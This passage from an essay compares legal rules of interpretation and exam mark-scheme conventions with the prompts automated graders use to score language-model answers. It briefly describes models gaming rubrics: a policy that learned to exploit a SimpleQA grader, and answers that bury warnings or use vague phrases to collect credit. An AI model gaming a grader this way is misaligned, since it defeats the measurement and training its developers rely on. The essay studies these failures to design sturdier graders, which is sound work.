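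Samuel Bronston's film company held 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962. Two years later it sought protection from its creditors, and a lawyer for one of them questioned Bronston under oath. The lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston truthfully said no. When the lawyer asked if he ever had, Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was also true, but Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

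A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and an appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a half-truth given in place of a proper answer could be a lie by implication. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), reversed it. The statute punishes witnesses who state what they do not believe, and Bronston believed what he said. Burger accepted that in casual conversation a listener might well infer that Bronston had never had a personal account. But the lawyer had heard a reply that did not fit the question and could have asked another to clear it up. Honest witnesses also miss the point of questions under pressure, and they might be afraid to testify if a jury could convict them for what they seemed to imply.

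Literal reading helped Bronston only because prosecutors were trying to prove a fault, so the case does not support literal grading in general. If a rubric had the criterion "discloses the personal account", a literal grader would deny him the point. Burger suspected that the answers were "shrewdly calculated to evade". The closest match in grading to the prosecutors' task is a criterion that deducts points, where the *Bronston* rule would protect the answer "some swelling is normal and usually passes" from a deduction.

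That protection is hard to justify in grading, because most graders receive one finished answer and cannot ask a follow-up question, although some newer designs allow it. Burger also noted that the law treats fraud more harshly than evasive testimony. A fraudster chooses and arranges the true statements that create the false impression, whereas in court the questioner largely controls what information comes out. A model chooses and arranges everything in its answer, so on this point it is closer to the fraudster.

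Even the perjury rule takes context into account. The trial judge had imagined someone who entered a store 50 times but, when asked how many times, said "five". Burger doubted that this was even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem under another statute in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans but told the people collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The Court held that the statute's ban on "false" statements does not cover misleading but true ones. It also agreed that context helps determine whether a statement is false, and sent the case back to the lower court.

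Justice Alito's separate opinion in *Thompson* gives the example of a child who eats all twelve cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, says "I ate three". She did eat three, but in context she is claiming to have eaten only three, which is false. Similarly, a patient might ask which of three other medicines to avoid with the new tablets, and get an answer that names only ibuprofen when two of the three are dangerous. The patient will conclude that the other two are safe. A grader that only checks whether the answer names ibuprofen will miss this false statement.

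### Ambiguity counts against the drafter

Contract law has a rule called contra proferentem, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". If a term has more than one reasonable meaning and the usual methods of interpretation don't settle which is right, the court chooses the meaning that is worse for the party who wrote it.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995). A couple had signed a brokerage firm's standard agreement. One clause sent disputes to arbitration under rules that allowed punitive damages. Another adopted New York law, which let courts but not arbitrators award them. The arbitrators awarded the couple $400,000 in punitive damages, and the firm objected. The Court sided with the couple because the firm had written both clauses and the customers had little reason to think they were giving up a remedy. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela*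 (2019), the Court stressed that the rule is a last resort because it assigns the loss from an ambiguity without determining what the parties meant.

Contra proferentem can also apply to whoever wrote an answer. Suppose the answer says, "If your ankles swell, hold the tablets and see a doctor." Hospital staff use "hold" to mean "stop giving for now", but a patient could reasonably think it means to keep taking them. The writer could have written "stop", so under this rule the answer loses the point. Few of the earlier examples need the rule, because an ordinary reading settles them.

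Contra proferentem, the rule that unclear wording is read against its author, can also apply to the author of the rubric. For example, the criterion might be "recommends stopping the drug or halving the dose and seeing a doctor", and the answer might say only "stop the drug". The criterion could require seeing a doctor with either option or only with the halved dose. The rubric's author could have been clearer, and the policy usually never sees the rubric, so in this case the answer gets the point.

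That result seems fair for an exam candidate, but in training it has a perverse effect because the rubric's author does not bear the loss. A firm that loses $400,000 over a badly drafted form will probably redraft it, but a grader's verdict changes only the policy, which in this case learns to leave out the doctor. It is better to remove the criterion from the reward until someone has rewritten it.

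Contra proferentem also cannot settle a case in which both authors were unclear. In the Thai bar exam study, the candidate can argue that the marking regulation did not say how many marks to deduct for a missing citation, but a strict examiner can reply that the candidate could have cited the section.

### One patent claim, two readings

A patent ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what the inventor can stop others from making. A broad claim covers more but is also more likely to cover something that already existed, which would make it invalid.

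The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Claim Interpretation; Broadest Reasonable Interpretation* (2019), a section of its examiners' manual, instructs examiners to give a claim the widest meaning its words reasonably allow and compare that meaning with earlier inventions. If it covers one of them, the examiner rejects the claim, so the standard is not charitable despite its name. The manual justifies the standard on the grounds that the applicant can then narrow the wording and try again. Settling the claim's scope early makes it less likely that someone will later read the patent as covering more than the inventor deserves.

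Courts read issued patents differently. In *Phillips v. AWH Corporation*, Judge Bryson (2005) considered a patent on steel wall panels for prisons, with internal "baffles". The company accused of copying the panels argued that the word excluded baffles at right angles to the wall. The court asked what a person skilled in the field would understand after reading the whole patent. Other claims specified baffles set at angles that deflect bullets, which would have been redundant if every baffle already had to be angled. The court therefore concluded that the word included baffles at right angles.

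The company also argued that the court should read the word narrowly because a broad reading would make the claims invalid. Bryson replied that courts choose a meaning to save a claim only when the claim is still ambiguous after they have tried every other tool of interpretation. This is a useful limit on charity because it keeps readers from choosing a meaning just to make the text succeed.

The two standards can give different results for the same claim. In *PPC Broadband, Inc. v. Corning Optical Communications RF, LLC*, Judge Moore (2016) examined a patent on a cable connector with a "continuity member", a part that touches the nut and the post so that the electrical ground runs through both. The parties disputed whether the part had to touch them constantly.

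- Under the *Phillips* standard, it did. The patent repeatedly described consistent contact, even with the connector only partly tightened, and its stated purpose was to prevent intermittent connections.
- Under the broadest reasonable interpretation, it did not. "Continuous" can also describe something unbroken in space, such as a line, and some passages described an unbroken path from part to part.

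Moore called the first reading correct and the second merely reasonable. But the case came from a Patent Office review that used the broad standard, so the second reading prevailed and the court upheld the office's rejection of 29 of the 32 claims in one of the patents. The other three claims also required the part to "maintain electrical continuity" while the nut was partly or fully tightened. That phrase requires constant contact under either standard, so the court set aside the rejection of those claims and sent them back to the office.

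The USPTO tells examiners that the broadest reasonable interpretation is not the broadest possible one. In one case in the manual, the office had read "flexible" foam to include crushed rigid foam, and the court rejected this reading because people in the trade know the difference. In another, the office read "restore hair growth" as requiring a return to the original head of hair, although specialists used the phrase for any increase. A grader following the same rule could not reject the sentence about the clinic by inventing a meaning that no patient would give it.

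Patents are written for specialists, so a specialist's understanding decides what the words mean. The tablet answer is written for a patient, so "hold the tablets" should fail, even though the same words would pass in a note to a nurse.

### Complaints written without a lawyer

An American lawsuit begins with a complaint, and the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it before anyone has produced evidence. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), a prisoner had written his own complaint about injuries and unfair treatment in solitary confinement. The Supreme Court held that judges must read such a complaint less strictly than one drafted by a lawyer, and it let the prisoner try to prove his case. It did the same in *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007) for a prisoner who said that officials had endangered his life by stopping his hepatitis C treatment.

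Two weeks before *Erickson*, the Court had made complaints harder to sustain. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their main evidence was that the companies had stayed out. The Court found that this was just as consistent with each company deciding for itself, and required facts that made an agreement plausible. One reason was that a weak complaint can force a defendant into years of expensive document searches. *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended the requirement to all federal civil cases and described a procedure in which the judge sets aside statements that merely assert a legal conclusion, then decides whether the remaining facts make the claim plausible.

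The two lines of cases conflict less than they first appear to. In *Hall v. Bellmon* (1991), a federal appeals court explained that when a plaintiff has no lawyer, judges should look past poor syntax, confused legal theories and missing citations, but should not supply missing facts. A grader could do the same, crediting the clumsy "bin the pills and get seen" but not "take appropriate steps". For the physics answer that included a claim to have met the rubric, the *Iqbal* procedure gives the same result as sceptical reading.

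There are two reasons for a grader to read less generously than the Court did in *Haines*. First, the Court was making allowances for people untrained in legal writing, while current language models write fluently and can usually state an instruction plainly if they have one. Second, a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss wins only the chance to present evidence, so later stages can expose a bad case if the judge read the complaint too generously, but usually no later stage corrects a grader's verdict.

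### A tax rule obeyed to the letter

The earlier cases concern unclear statements. *Gregory v. Helvering* concerns conduct that fit the wording of a clear rule, so it is relevant to how a grader should read the rubric.

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. If the company had distributed the shares to her as a dividend, she would have owed tax on their full value. Instead she created a new company on September 18. Three days later the old company transferred the shares to the new one, which issued all its stock to her. On September 24 she dissolved the new company, took the shares and sold them for $133,333.33. The law exempted stock distributed in a corporate "reorganization", which it defined to include a transfer of assets from one company to another if the first company or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. The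 transfer met every element of that definition, so she reported only a capital gain of about $76,000.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court rejected Gregory's tax scheme. The Court agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and it set her motive aside. It asked whether what she did was "the thing which the statute intended". The statute covered transfers made under a plan of reorganization, which the Court took to mean reorganizing a business. The new company had no business and existed for six days to pass on the shares.

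A grader could apply the same test to the answer that buried the swelling warning in a long list, just below advice to double the dose. The answer contains the criterion's words, but a criterion like this exists to get the patient to stop taking the drug, and the answer as a whole does not tell the patient to do that. The grader could hardly know whether the model was gaming the rubric, but it does not have to decide, because the *Gregory* test depends on what the answer does, not why the model wrote it.

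Appealing to purpose is risky when the grader is generous, however. "Take appropriate steps" also serves patient safety in some loose sense, and a grader could cite that purpose to award the point. *Gregory* doesn't support this, since the Court used purpose to refuse a benefit to someone who had met the statute's wording, not to grant one to someone who had missed it. The lower court's opinion, the Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), supports a caution in the other direction, because it accepts that the more detail a statute contains, the less room there is to interpret it. When a rubric's author has specified exactly which precautions count, a grader should be slow to add further conditions in the name of purpose.

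### Whether the author gets another try

The rules differ in who could have been clearer, whether the author can revise the text, and which mistake does more damage.

| Situation | Who could have been clearer | Can the author revise? | Costlier mistake | Resulting reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive testimony | The witness, though the lawyer could have asked again | Yes, if the lawyer asks | Convicting an honest witness | Literal, in light of the question |
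| Ambiguous contract | The drafter | Only in future contracts | Surprising the party who did not draft it | Against the drafter |
| Patent application | The applicant | Yes | Granting too broad a claim | Widest reasonable meaning, against the applicant |
| Issued patent in court | The inventor | No | Either one, for the inventor or for competitors | What a skilled reader understands |
| Complaint without a lawyer | The plaintiff, with difficulty | Often | Dismissing a good case | Generous about form, not about missing facts |
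| Tax exemption | Congress | Only for future cases | Exempting an empty transaction | By purpose |

The patent rows make the best comparison because both concern the same kind of text, and the main difference is whether the author can still amend it. Some invented numbers show why that could justify a different reading. Suppose that in both cases a doubtful phrase has a 60% chance of being good, and wrongly accepting a bad one does 10 units of harm. Accepting the phrase then does 4 units of harm on average. If refusal is final and wrongly refusing a good phrase also does 10 units of harm, refusing does 6 on average, so the reader should accept. If the author can reword the phrase, so that wrongly refusing a good one does only 1 unit of harm, refusing does 0.6 on average, and the reader should refuse.

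Patent practice mostly follows this logic. Moore notes that even the Patent Office uses the *Phillips* standard when it re-examines an expired patent, because nobody can amend an expired claim. One exception was the kind of review that *PPC Broadband* went through, in which the office read claims broadly even though owners had no automatic right to amend them. The Supreme Court upheld its authority to do so in June 2016, according to *How Construed?*, a digest of patent decisions by the law firm Klarquist. The office switched those reviews to the *Phillips* standard in 2018, mainly for consistency with the courts.

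This argument implies that a grader should read answers differently when measuring a model than when training it. In an evaluation, the model has already submitted its answer, so the grader should look for the most accurate reading, as a court does with an issued patent. Reading the answer too generously or too strictly would distort the score. In training, the model can't revise its answer either, but it will write many more answers to similar questions, so refusing credit for one doubtful phrase does little harm if a clearer phrase can earn the point next time. The grader can therefore act like a patent examiner, considering every meaning that a sensible patient might take from the answer and giving credit only if all of them satisfy the criterion.

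The two approaches give the same result for most of the tablet answers. Under both, the grader credits the sentence about the clinic and rejects "take appropriate steps", but the results can differ for "hold the tablets". If most patients would understand it as "stop", a grader used for measurement should credit it, but a grader used for training should reject it because a sizeable minority could keep taking the drug.

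A second try helps only if the policy can find the clearer wording. A patent examiner explains each rejection in writing, but under GRPO the policy can learn only from the other answers in the group. If 5% of the policy's answers state the instruction plainly, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one that does. If only 1% do, the chance is 15%. When no answer in the group states it plainly, all of them fail that criterion under strict grading, and the policy learns nothing about it. The argument for strictness is therefore weakest early in training and on points the model rarely makes.

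### Where the analogy fails

Some of these rules rest on concerns that have no clear counterpart in grading, such as fair notice. Competitors read patents to find out what they may build, so courts hold inventors to their words even when the result is absurd. The USPTO manual cites a claim that called for heating dough to between 400 and 850 degrees Fahrenheit. The inventor presumably meant the oven temperature, since dough that hot would burn, but the court held that the claim meant the temperature of the dough. Someone following a recipe with the same slip would set the oven to 400 degrees, and a grader should read the recipe the same way.

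Fair notice also requires the public to know the law in advance. A secret tax code would be intolerable, but developers have good reason to hide a rubric from the model being trained, which could otherwise tailor its answers to the criteria.

In *Bronston*, where a defendant's liberty was at stake, Burger read the perjury statute narrowly, partly because prosecution is a drastic response to a bad answer and the threat of it could keep honest witnesses away. *Haines* protected a prisoner's access to a court. Refusing a model one point on a rubric takes away neither liberty nor access to a court, so a grader has less reason to resolve doubts in the writer's favour.

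Judges' limited authority explains much of *Gregory*. They cannot rewrite a tax statute, so when someone finds a gap in it, they have to work out what Congress intended. A developer who finds the same kind of gap in a rubric can rewrite the criterion and regrade the answers the same day, so there is less need to guess at its purpose. Such guesses are also less reliable in grading, because a grader may infer a different purpose for the same criterion from one answer to the next, whereas later courts have to follow a Supreme Court ruling on what a statute means.

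The law can also tolerate a few successful evasions, because most witnesses and taxpayers don't look for them and those who do may face penalties. But training makes a model use any phrase that gets undeserved credit more often, so a rule strict enough for the occasional clever witness may still be too generous for a grader.

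## Reading rules written for examiners and for automated graders

Courts can settle how to read a text after a dispute arises, but exam boards have to decide beforehand, because many examiners mark the same paper and should mark it the same way. Developers of automated graders also decide beforehand, when they write the grading prompt. Exam boards and developers publish many of their rules.

### Conventions in exam mark schemes

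The general advice from two British exam boards differs in emphasis but is compatible. Pearson Edexcel's *Functional Skills Mathematics Mark Scheme* (2023) tells examiners to reward learners for what they have shown and not to penalise omissions. The marking rules in OCR's *Mark scheme breadth in biology* (2022) begin with "Mark strictly to the mark scheme." Not penalising an omission is different from crediting the omitted point. If the tablet question carried one mark for "stop the drug" and one for "see a doctor", a student who wrote only "see a doctor" would get one mark under either rule.

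Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* includes the abbreviation "o.w.t.t.e.", for "or words to that effect", which covers answers that differ from the scheme's wording but keep its meaning. If a chemistry scheme gives a mark for "particles collide more often" as the reason heating speeds up a reaction, "the bits bump into each other more times a second" also gets the mark. Students therefore gain nothing by memorising the scheme's phrases, which a literal grader would reward. Under AQA's *AS and A-level Chemistry Mark scheme instructions for examiners*, phonetic spellings of technical terms earn credit unless they could be confused with another term, so "flurine" passes but "alkine", which could be alkane, alkene or alkyne, does not.

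If the student writes "the particles hit each other more", this could mean more often, as the scheme requires, or harder, which is a different point. Cambridge's "benefit of doubt" allows the mark when an answer is "not wholly satisfactory" but the marker feels that the student has done enough. This charitable reading invites an exploit, since a student who can't remember which point is right does best to write the vaguer phrase. OCR's version is safer. Its examiners may give the benefit of the doubt to a crossed-out answer if it is legible and the candidate wrote no replacement. The examiner can read the answer and doubts only whether the candidate still wanted to submit it.

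Boards also credit some points that the candidate never wrote down, if there is evidence that the candidate knew them. In Cambridge's physics marking, a "B mark" requires the point itself to appear in the answer, while a "C mark" requires only later working that shows the candidate must have known it. A candidate who writes "120 ÷ 8 = 15 m/s" can get the C mark for "speed is distance divided by time" without stating the equation. Writing "I used the correct equation" would earn nothing, because it claims knowledge without using it.

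The "error carried forward" rule keeps a student from losing several marks for one mistake. Suppose a student has to convert a patient's weight from 154 pounds to kilograms and then calculate a dose of 2 mg per kilogram. The right answers are 70 kg and 140 mg. The student divides by 2 instead of 2.2, gets 77 kg, and gives a dose of 154 mg. The student loses the first mark, but the second step is correct for a patient of 77 kg, so the examiner awards its mark. A student who wrote only "154 mg" would get neither mark, which discourages students from leaving out steps they are unsure of. Cambridge applies the rule only to marks that the scheme labels for it. Otherwise a student could start from a wrong value that made the rest trivial and still collect every later mark.

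AQA's rule for lists, "right + wrong = wrong", is probably the most useful convention for graders. When a student gives more answers than the question asks for, each wrong answer cancels a right one. Suppose a two-mark question asks for two halogens, and a student is sure of chlorine but can't choose between iodine and oxygen. Listing all three scores 1, because oxygen cancels one of the two right answers. Writing chlorine and guessing between the other two scores 2 or 1, an average of 1.5, so the student does better on average by choosing. Without the rule, listing all three would always score 2.

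The penalty depends on what the extra answer is. AQA's examiners do not penalise neutral additions, and Cambridge's mark schemes use "NOT" for a wrong answer that cancels a right one and "IGNORE" for one that examiners can disregard. AQA's examiners may also withhold full marks from a longer answer if it is a bulleted list with no logical flow between its points. Under that rule, a grader could withhold full marks from the answer that buried its warning about swelling in a list of twenty.

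### How examiners read unclear answers

In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked why experienced examiners disagree. They recruited three groups of biology examiners and four of English language examiners. Each group worked on 100 scripts from summer 2016. Every examiner marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed 50 that already had another examiner's marks and notes. The researchers then picked out answers with revealing patterns of disagreement and spent a day discussing them with each group.

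In biology, 51 of the 64 answers they discussed involved "inferential uncertainty", meaning that the answer gave too little evidence of what the candidate knew or meant. Lapses of attention affected 23 answers, misuse of the mark scheme 21, and an imprecise mark scheme 15. An answer could fall into more than one category. In English, imprecise mark schemes were the most common cause, though inferential uncertainty affected 35 of 56 answers.

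Some disputed inferences were small. One biology candidate wrote "mindset" where the scheme had "psychological effects", and an examiner said the answer could get 2 marks or 4 depending on whether that counted. Other inferences were large. One question asked why levels of glycogen, a stored form of sugar, would differ between a healthy man and a man with untreated diabetes. A candidate's answer ended with "Glycogen levels would be a lot lower for the healthy man". Some examiners assumed that the candidate had meant "than for the healthy man", which reverses the meaning and makes the answer correct. Participants described such marking as "doing a lot of work on behalf of the candidate". Marks for that answer covered the whole available range.

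Examiners also made the same mistakes as a keyword matcher. One candidate wrote that blood "vasoconstricts" and got credit for the word, although it is the blood vessels that narrow. Another gave two correct and two incorrect features of fungal cells. That mark scheme had no rule for the case, so some examiners ignored the errors and gave 2 marks, while others took one off.

Every script came from a pool that schools had already sent back for review, so these proportions do not describe ordinary marking. The examiners were also explaining marks they did not always remember giving. Even so, senior examiners who had just practised applying the scheme drew different conclusions from the same sentence.

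### SimpleQA and its revision

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one correct answer each. Its grader receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The grader's prompt is long and full of examples, many about the names of Barack Obama's children.

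Under several clauses, the grader should ignore capitals, punctuation, grammar and word order, and accept a misspelled name if it is clearly the same name, such as "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung". The grader should also accept answers that leave out something the question makes obvious. "San Francisco" is enough for "San Francisco, California" when the question is which city OpenAI has its headquarters in, and "Michelle" is enough for the name of Obama's wife.

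Under the prompt, "Malia" on its own is incorrect, but an answer that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other child is "not attempted". Grice's theory explains the difference. A reader given one name will conclude that there is only one child, which is false. Admitting that there is another child cancels this implicature, so the answer is incomplete but not misleading. In this example, the grader has to infer unstated meaning to refuse credit.

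A numerical answer must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is 120k citations, 115k and 124k pass and 113k fails. The prompt's later example of optional units contradicts this rule. It accepts "1.75" for a height of "1.73 m" because the question already specified metres, although 1.75 is wrong in the last figure.

A correct answer can still be graded correct when the model hedges, as in "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure." Hedging doesn't change the grade for a wrong name, but it can for a wrong number, because "100k" is incorrect whereas "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

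In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised both the questions and the grading prompt. To find the prompt's weak points, they had the original grader mark each answer ten times at a high randomness setting, then read the answers on which its verdicts varied most. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour.

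The revision replaces the rule about significant figures with a range written into each reference answer. Small counts must be exact, medium quantities get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones get about 5%. Under the old rule, an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle counted as wrong because the reference was 2,111,578. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

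The revision also changes how the grader marks answers with more than one candidate. Under the original prompt, the grader marks "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie" incorrect. Under the new one, the grader marks it as not attempted unless the model eventually commits to one candidate, in which case the grader judges that candidate. Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that a model never gains by running through several guesses.

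The revised rule penalizes hedged answers less than the original did. SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 40 wrong, and gives two candidate answers, one of them right, to another 20. It would score 40% under the original rule and 44% under the revised rule, because the 20 hedges no longer count as attempts. If the grader counted the hedges as correct, the model would score 60%.

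The difference between the two rules can disappear in training. *When the Judge Gets Played* describes a policy that learned to exploit a grader that used the SimpleQA prompt. The developer gave a reward of 1 for "correct" and 0 for everything else, so a wrong guess earned the same reward as an honest "I don't know".

Shortening the prompt also changes the reading standard. The version in *Cortex* (2026) has one line per grade and none of the examples. Under it, a grader marks incomplete answers as incorrect and answers "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted, so "take appropriate steps" would get no credit. But this version omits the clauses on typos and on details implied by the question, so a grader could decide that "San Francisco" is incomplete.

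### Final answers, and answers that contain the truth somewhere

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets very difficult questions with definite answers. Its grader first copies out the response's final, exact answer, or writes "None" if there isn't one. It then explains whether there are "meaningful differences" between that and the reference answer, without trying to solve the problem. Scale AI, which helped to produce the benchmark, uses OpenAI's o3-mini for both steps. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark independently, allows a small margin on numerical answers.

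Extracting the answer first keeps the grader from crediting a response that mentions the right answer in its reasoning but settles on another, or on none. The protection is incomplete because the reference answer is already in the prompt during extraction. If a response doesn't clearly choose between two candidates, the grader could extract the one that matches the reference as the "final" answer. A developer could avoid this by having one model extract the answer without seeing the reference and another compare the two.

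When an answer is chatty, it seems natural to apply a looser rule and accept the answer if any part of it contains the correct information. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write more warmly, then scored their factual and medical answers with GPT-4o. When asked in which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born, one warm model opened with "Oh, I get it now", gave "Oran, Algeria", and added a "fun fact" about the family moving to France.

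That rule would rightly ignore the padding, but it would also pass an answer that offered Algeria and Tunisia. It would be particularly risky in a study of reliability. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. If some wrong answers mentioned the right one in passing, a grader following the "any part" rule would pass them, and the study would understate that increase. The researchers checked their scoring against human annotations of 470 outputs, half of them from these tasks.

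The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is nearly as permissive. The grader marks an answer correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and ignores explanations and hedging. Ignoring hedging makes sense in a study of how models express confidence, because such a study needs to measure hedging separately. "Covers" is harder to defend, because "the Bay Area" arguably covers San Francisco without naming the city.

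### HealthBench and the meaning of "such as"

HealthBench graders judge one criterion at a time. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental-health subset, reproduces the full grading prompt and uses it with graders from three developers. As in the prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used, an answer must meet every part of a criterion, except for examples introduced by "such as" or a similar phrase. The answer "does not have to include all of the examples", which could mean that it needs only some of them or none.

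A worked example partly settles the matter. The criterion requires a warning that iron tablets can upset the stomach or bowels, and it lists nausea, vomiting and constipation after "such as". An answer that gives this warning but mentions only cramps passes, although cramps are not on the list. It makes the general claim and gives its own example. The prompt does not cover an answer that makes the general claim with no example. For a criterion like "recommends precautions such as stopping the drug and seeing a doctor", a grader could therefore pass an answer that says only "take precautions".

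Other instructions cover criteria that describe something undesirable and carry negative points. For these, the grader should still report whether the answer meets the description, not whether the answer is good. *JHealthBench-L* uses the same prompt and, like OpenAI's original code, shows the points next to the criterion. The grader can therefore see which verdict would help the answer, and a charitable grader might choose it.

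The grading prompt in *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, fills several of these gaps. The grader accepts synonyms, abbreviations and reasonable mixtures of Chinese and English, and must not insist on the rubric's wording. But an answer that is "vague, generic, or only partially satisfies the item" does not meet the criterion. An answer can skip the rubric's examples after "such as" only if it still conveys the core clinical point. A grader following this prompt would credit the sentence about the clinic and reject "take appropriate steps", as an ordinary reader would.

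*NPCBench* is closer to literal reading when the grader looks for errors. It requires the grader to identify specific offending content before marking an error. This stops the grader from inventing faults, but it might also mean that an answer loses no points for saying "some swelling is normal and usually passes".

### One hedged answer under each set of rules

Wei and colleagues use a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. Suppose a model replies, "It was either Wout Weghorst or Virgil van Dijk, but I'm not sure which." For the two rubric prompts, suppose the criterion is "states that Wout Weghorst scored".

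| Rules | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AQA list rule | No mark | The wrong name cancels the right one |
| Cambridge International | Depends on the scheme | "NOT van Dijk" cancels the mark, "IGNORE van Dijk" does not |
| SimpleQA, original prompt | Incorrect | A hedged contradiction is still a contradiction |
| SimpleQA Verified prompt | Not attempted | The answer never commits to one candidate |
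| *Cortex* prompt | Incorrect or not attempted | It contains a wrong candidate and also admits uncertainty |
| Humanity's Last Exam prompt | Probably incorrect | There is no single final answer to extract |
| HealthBench prompt | Unclear, probably not met | No rule on hedging, but the answer does not state that Weghorst scored |
| *NPCBench* prompt | Not met | Partial satisfaction fails, unless the criterion allows uncertainty |
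| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* prompt | Probably correct | The answer covers the reference, and the grader ignores hedging |
| "Any part" rule | Correct | The right name is in the answer |

Most of the rules refuse credit, but for different reasons, and a small change to the answer can make them disagree. If the model writes, "It might have been van Dijk, but I think it was Weghorst," SimpleQA Verified marks it correct because the model has committed to an answer. The original SimpleQA prompt allows hedging only if the response contains no incorrect information, so its grader could still fail this one. The newer rule seems better here, because a person who read that sentence would learn the right name.

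### Tolerance of form and tolerance of content

Most of these rules forgive either differences of form, such as spelling, units or phrasing, or missing or different content. One can tell which by replacing the answer's words with those of the reference or rubric and checking whether a reader who has the question would learn anything new. If so, the rule forgives differences of content. A grader that fills in missing content has to get it from somewhere, and the source matters.

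| Rule | Tolerates | Where the grader finds what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, phonetic spelling, synonyms, "or words to that effect" | Form | Nothing is missing |
| Omitted units, surname or state | Form | In the question |
| C marks for unstated steps | Content | In the rest of the answer |
| Numerical margins | Content, within a limit | The developer sets the margin beforehand |
| Benefit of the doubt, "implies or covers" | Content | Often in the mark scheme or reference answer |

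An ordinary reader could apply the first three rules, but giving the benefit of the doubt often depends on information that only the examiner has. For example, the examiner reads "The particles hit each other more" as "more often" because they have just seen "more often" in the mark scheme.

Numerical margins are unusual because they can accept a different claim, such as 180 stars per hour instead of 200. They are fairly safe because the developer sets them before seeing any answer, so a grader can't stretch them to rescue a particular response. The right margin depends on the use. A 1% error in the length of a cycle race hardly matters, but one wrong digit makes a phone number useless, and Haas and colleagues allow no margin for identifiers of that kind.

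The "such as" exception also allows missing content, but only within a list that the rubric marks as optional. Under error carried forward, the examiner credits a step done correctly from a wrong starting value, but still treats that value as wrong.

### What graders do with the rules

A written rule is evidence of what its author wanted, but a grader may not follow it. Haas and colleagues could find weak points in the SimpleQA prompt only because the same grader, given the same prompt and answer, sometimes returned different verdicts. Their high randomness setting exaggerated this inconsistency more for some answers than for others, which made the difficult cases visible.

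Wei and colleagues' checks are also less conclusive than they look. They read 300 graded answers, 100 with each verdict, and disagreed with the grader on only two. In a separate check of the questions, a human trainer answered 1,000 of them, and the grader marked 56 incorrect. The researchers read all 56 and found that 15 were right, so more than a quarter of the answers marked incorrect were false negatives, despite the prompt's many clauses on tolerance. Human answers may be harder to grade than the answers from models in the first check, and Wei and colleagues did not check the other 944 for false positives.

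Telling a grader to follow a convention may not improve its marks either. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested an instruction to continue a student's unclear or incomplete mathematical reasoning in the student's own direction before scoring, which resembles error carried forward. The exact-match rate was 36.6%, compared with 37.7% for the ordinary prompt.

Human examiners get training as well as written instructions. Before marking live papers, AQA's examiners mark at least ten training answers to each question, compare their marks with the lead examiner's, and discuss the results with a team leader. The nearest equivalent for an automated grader is the handful of worked examples in its prompt.

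The Thai bar essays show that even trained examiners need the rule to cover the case. On the ten essays where the regulation determined the mark, Akarajaradwong and colleagues report agreement of 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the five essays about good faith, which include the three with the missing citation, agreement was −0.34, worse than chance. Three leading language models reached 0.77 across all 15 essays. They had filled the gap in the same way, by agreeing with the two more generous examiners, so their high score doesn't show that the regulation was clear.

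## Experiments that change the grader and keep the answers fixed

Researchers can test the effect of a grading rule by giving the same answers to graders with different instructions and comparing the marks. Three studies from 2026 did this with stricter or more lenient instructions.

Telling a grader to be strict could simply lower its marks, or it could make the grader read more closely and notice what an answer leaves out. Suppose a grader gives marks out of ten for how clearly an answer tells a patient what to do about swelling.

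| Answer | Original grader | Harsher scoring | Closer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop the tablets and see a doctor" | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| "That's the end of these tablets for you, and you belong in a clinic" | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| "Take appropriate steps" | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The harsher grader takes three marks off every answer. With a pass mark of 5, it fails "take appropriate steps", but it also fails the sentence about the clinic. The original grader scored those two answers equally, so the harsher one does too, and no pass mark can separate them. Only the closer reader gives them different scores. In training, the harsher marks would change nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and every answer has lost the same three marks.

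### What a longer prompt did to ten graders

Vaugrante and Hagendorff built their 60 grader set-ups from ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The minimal prompt gave a brief instruction, the short one added guidance and four examples, and the long one added marking principles, a five-step procedure and 14 examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the 600 answers.

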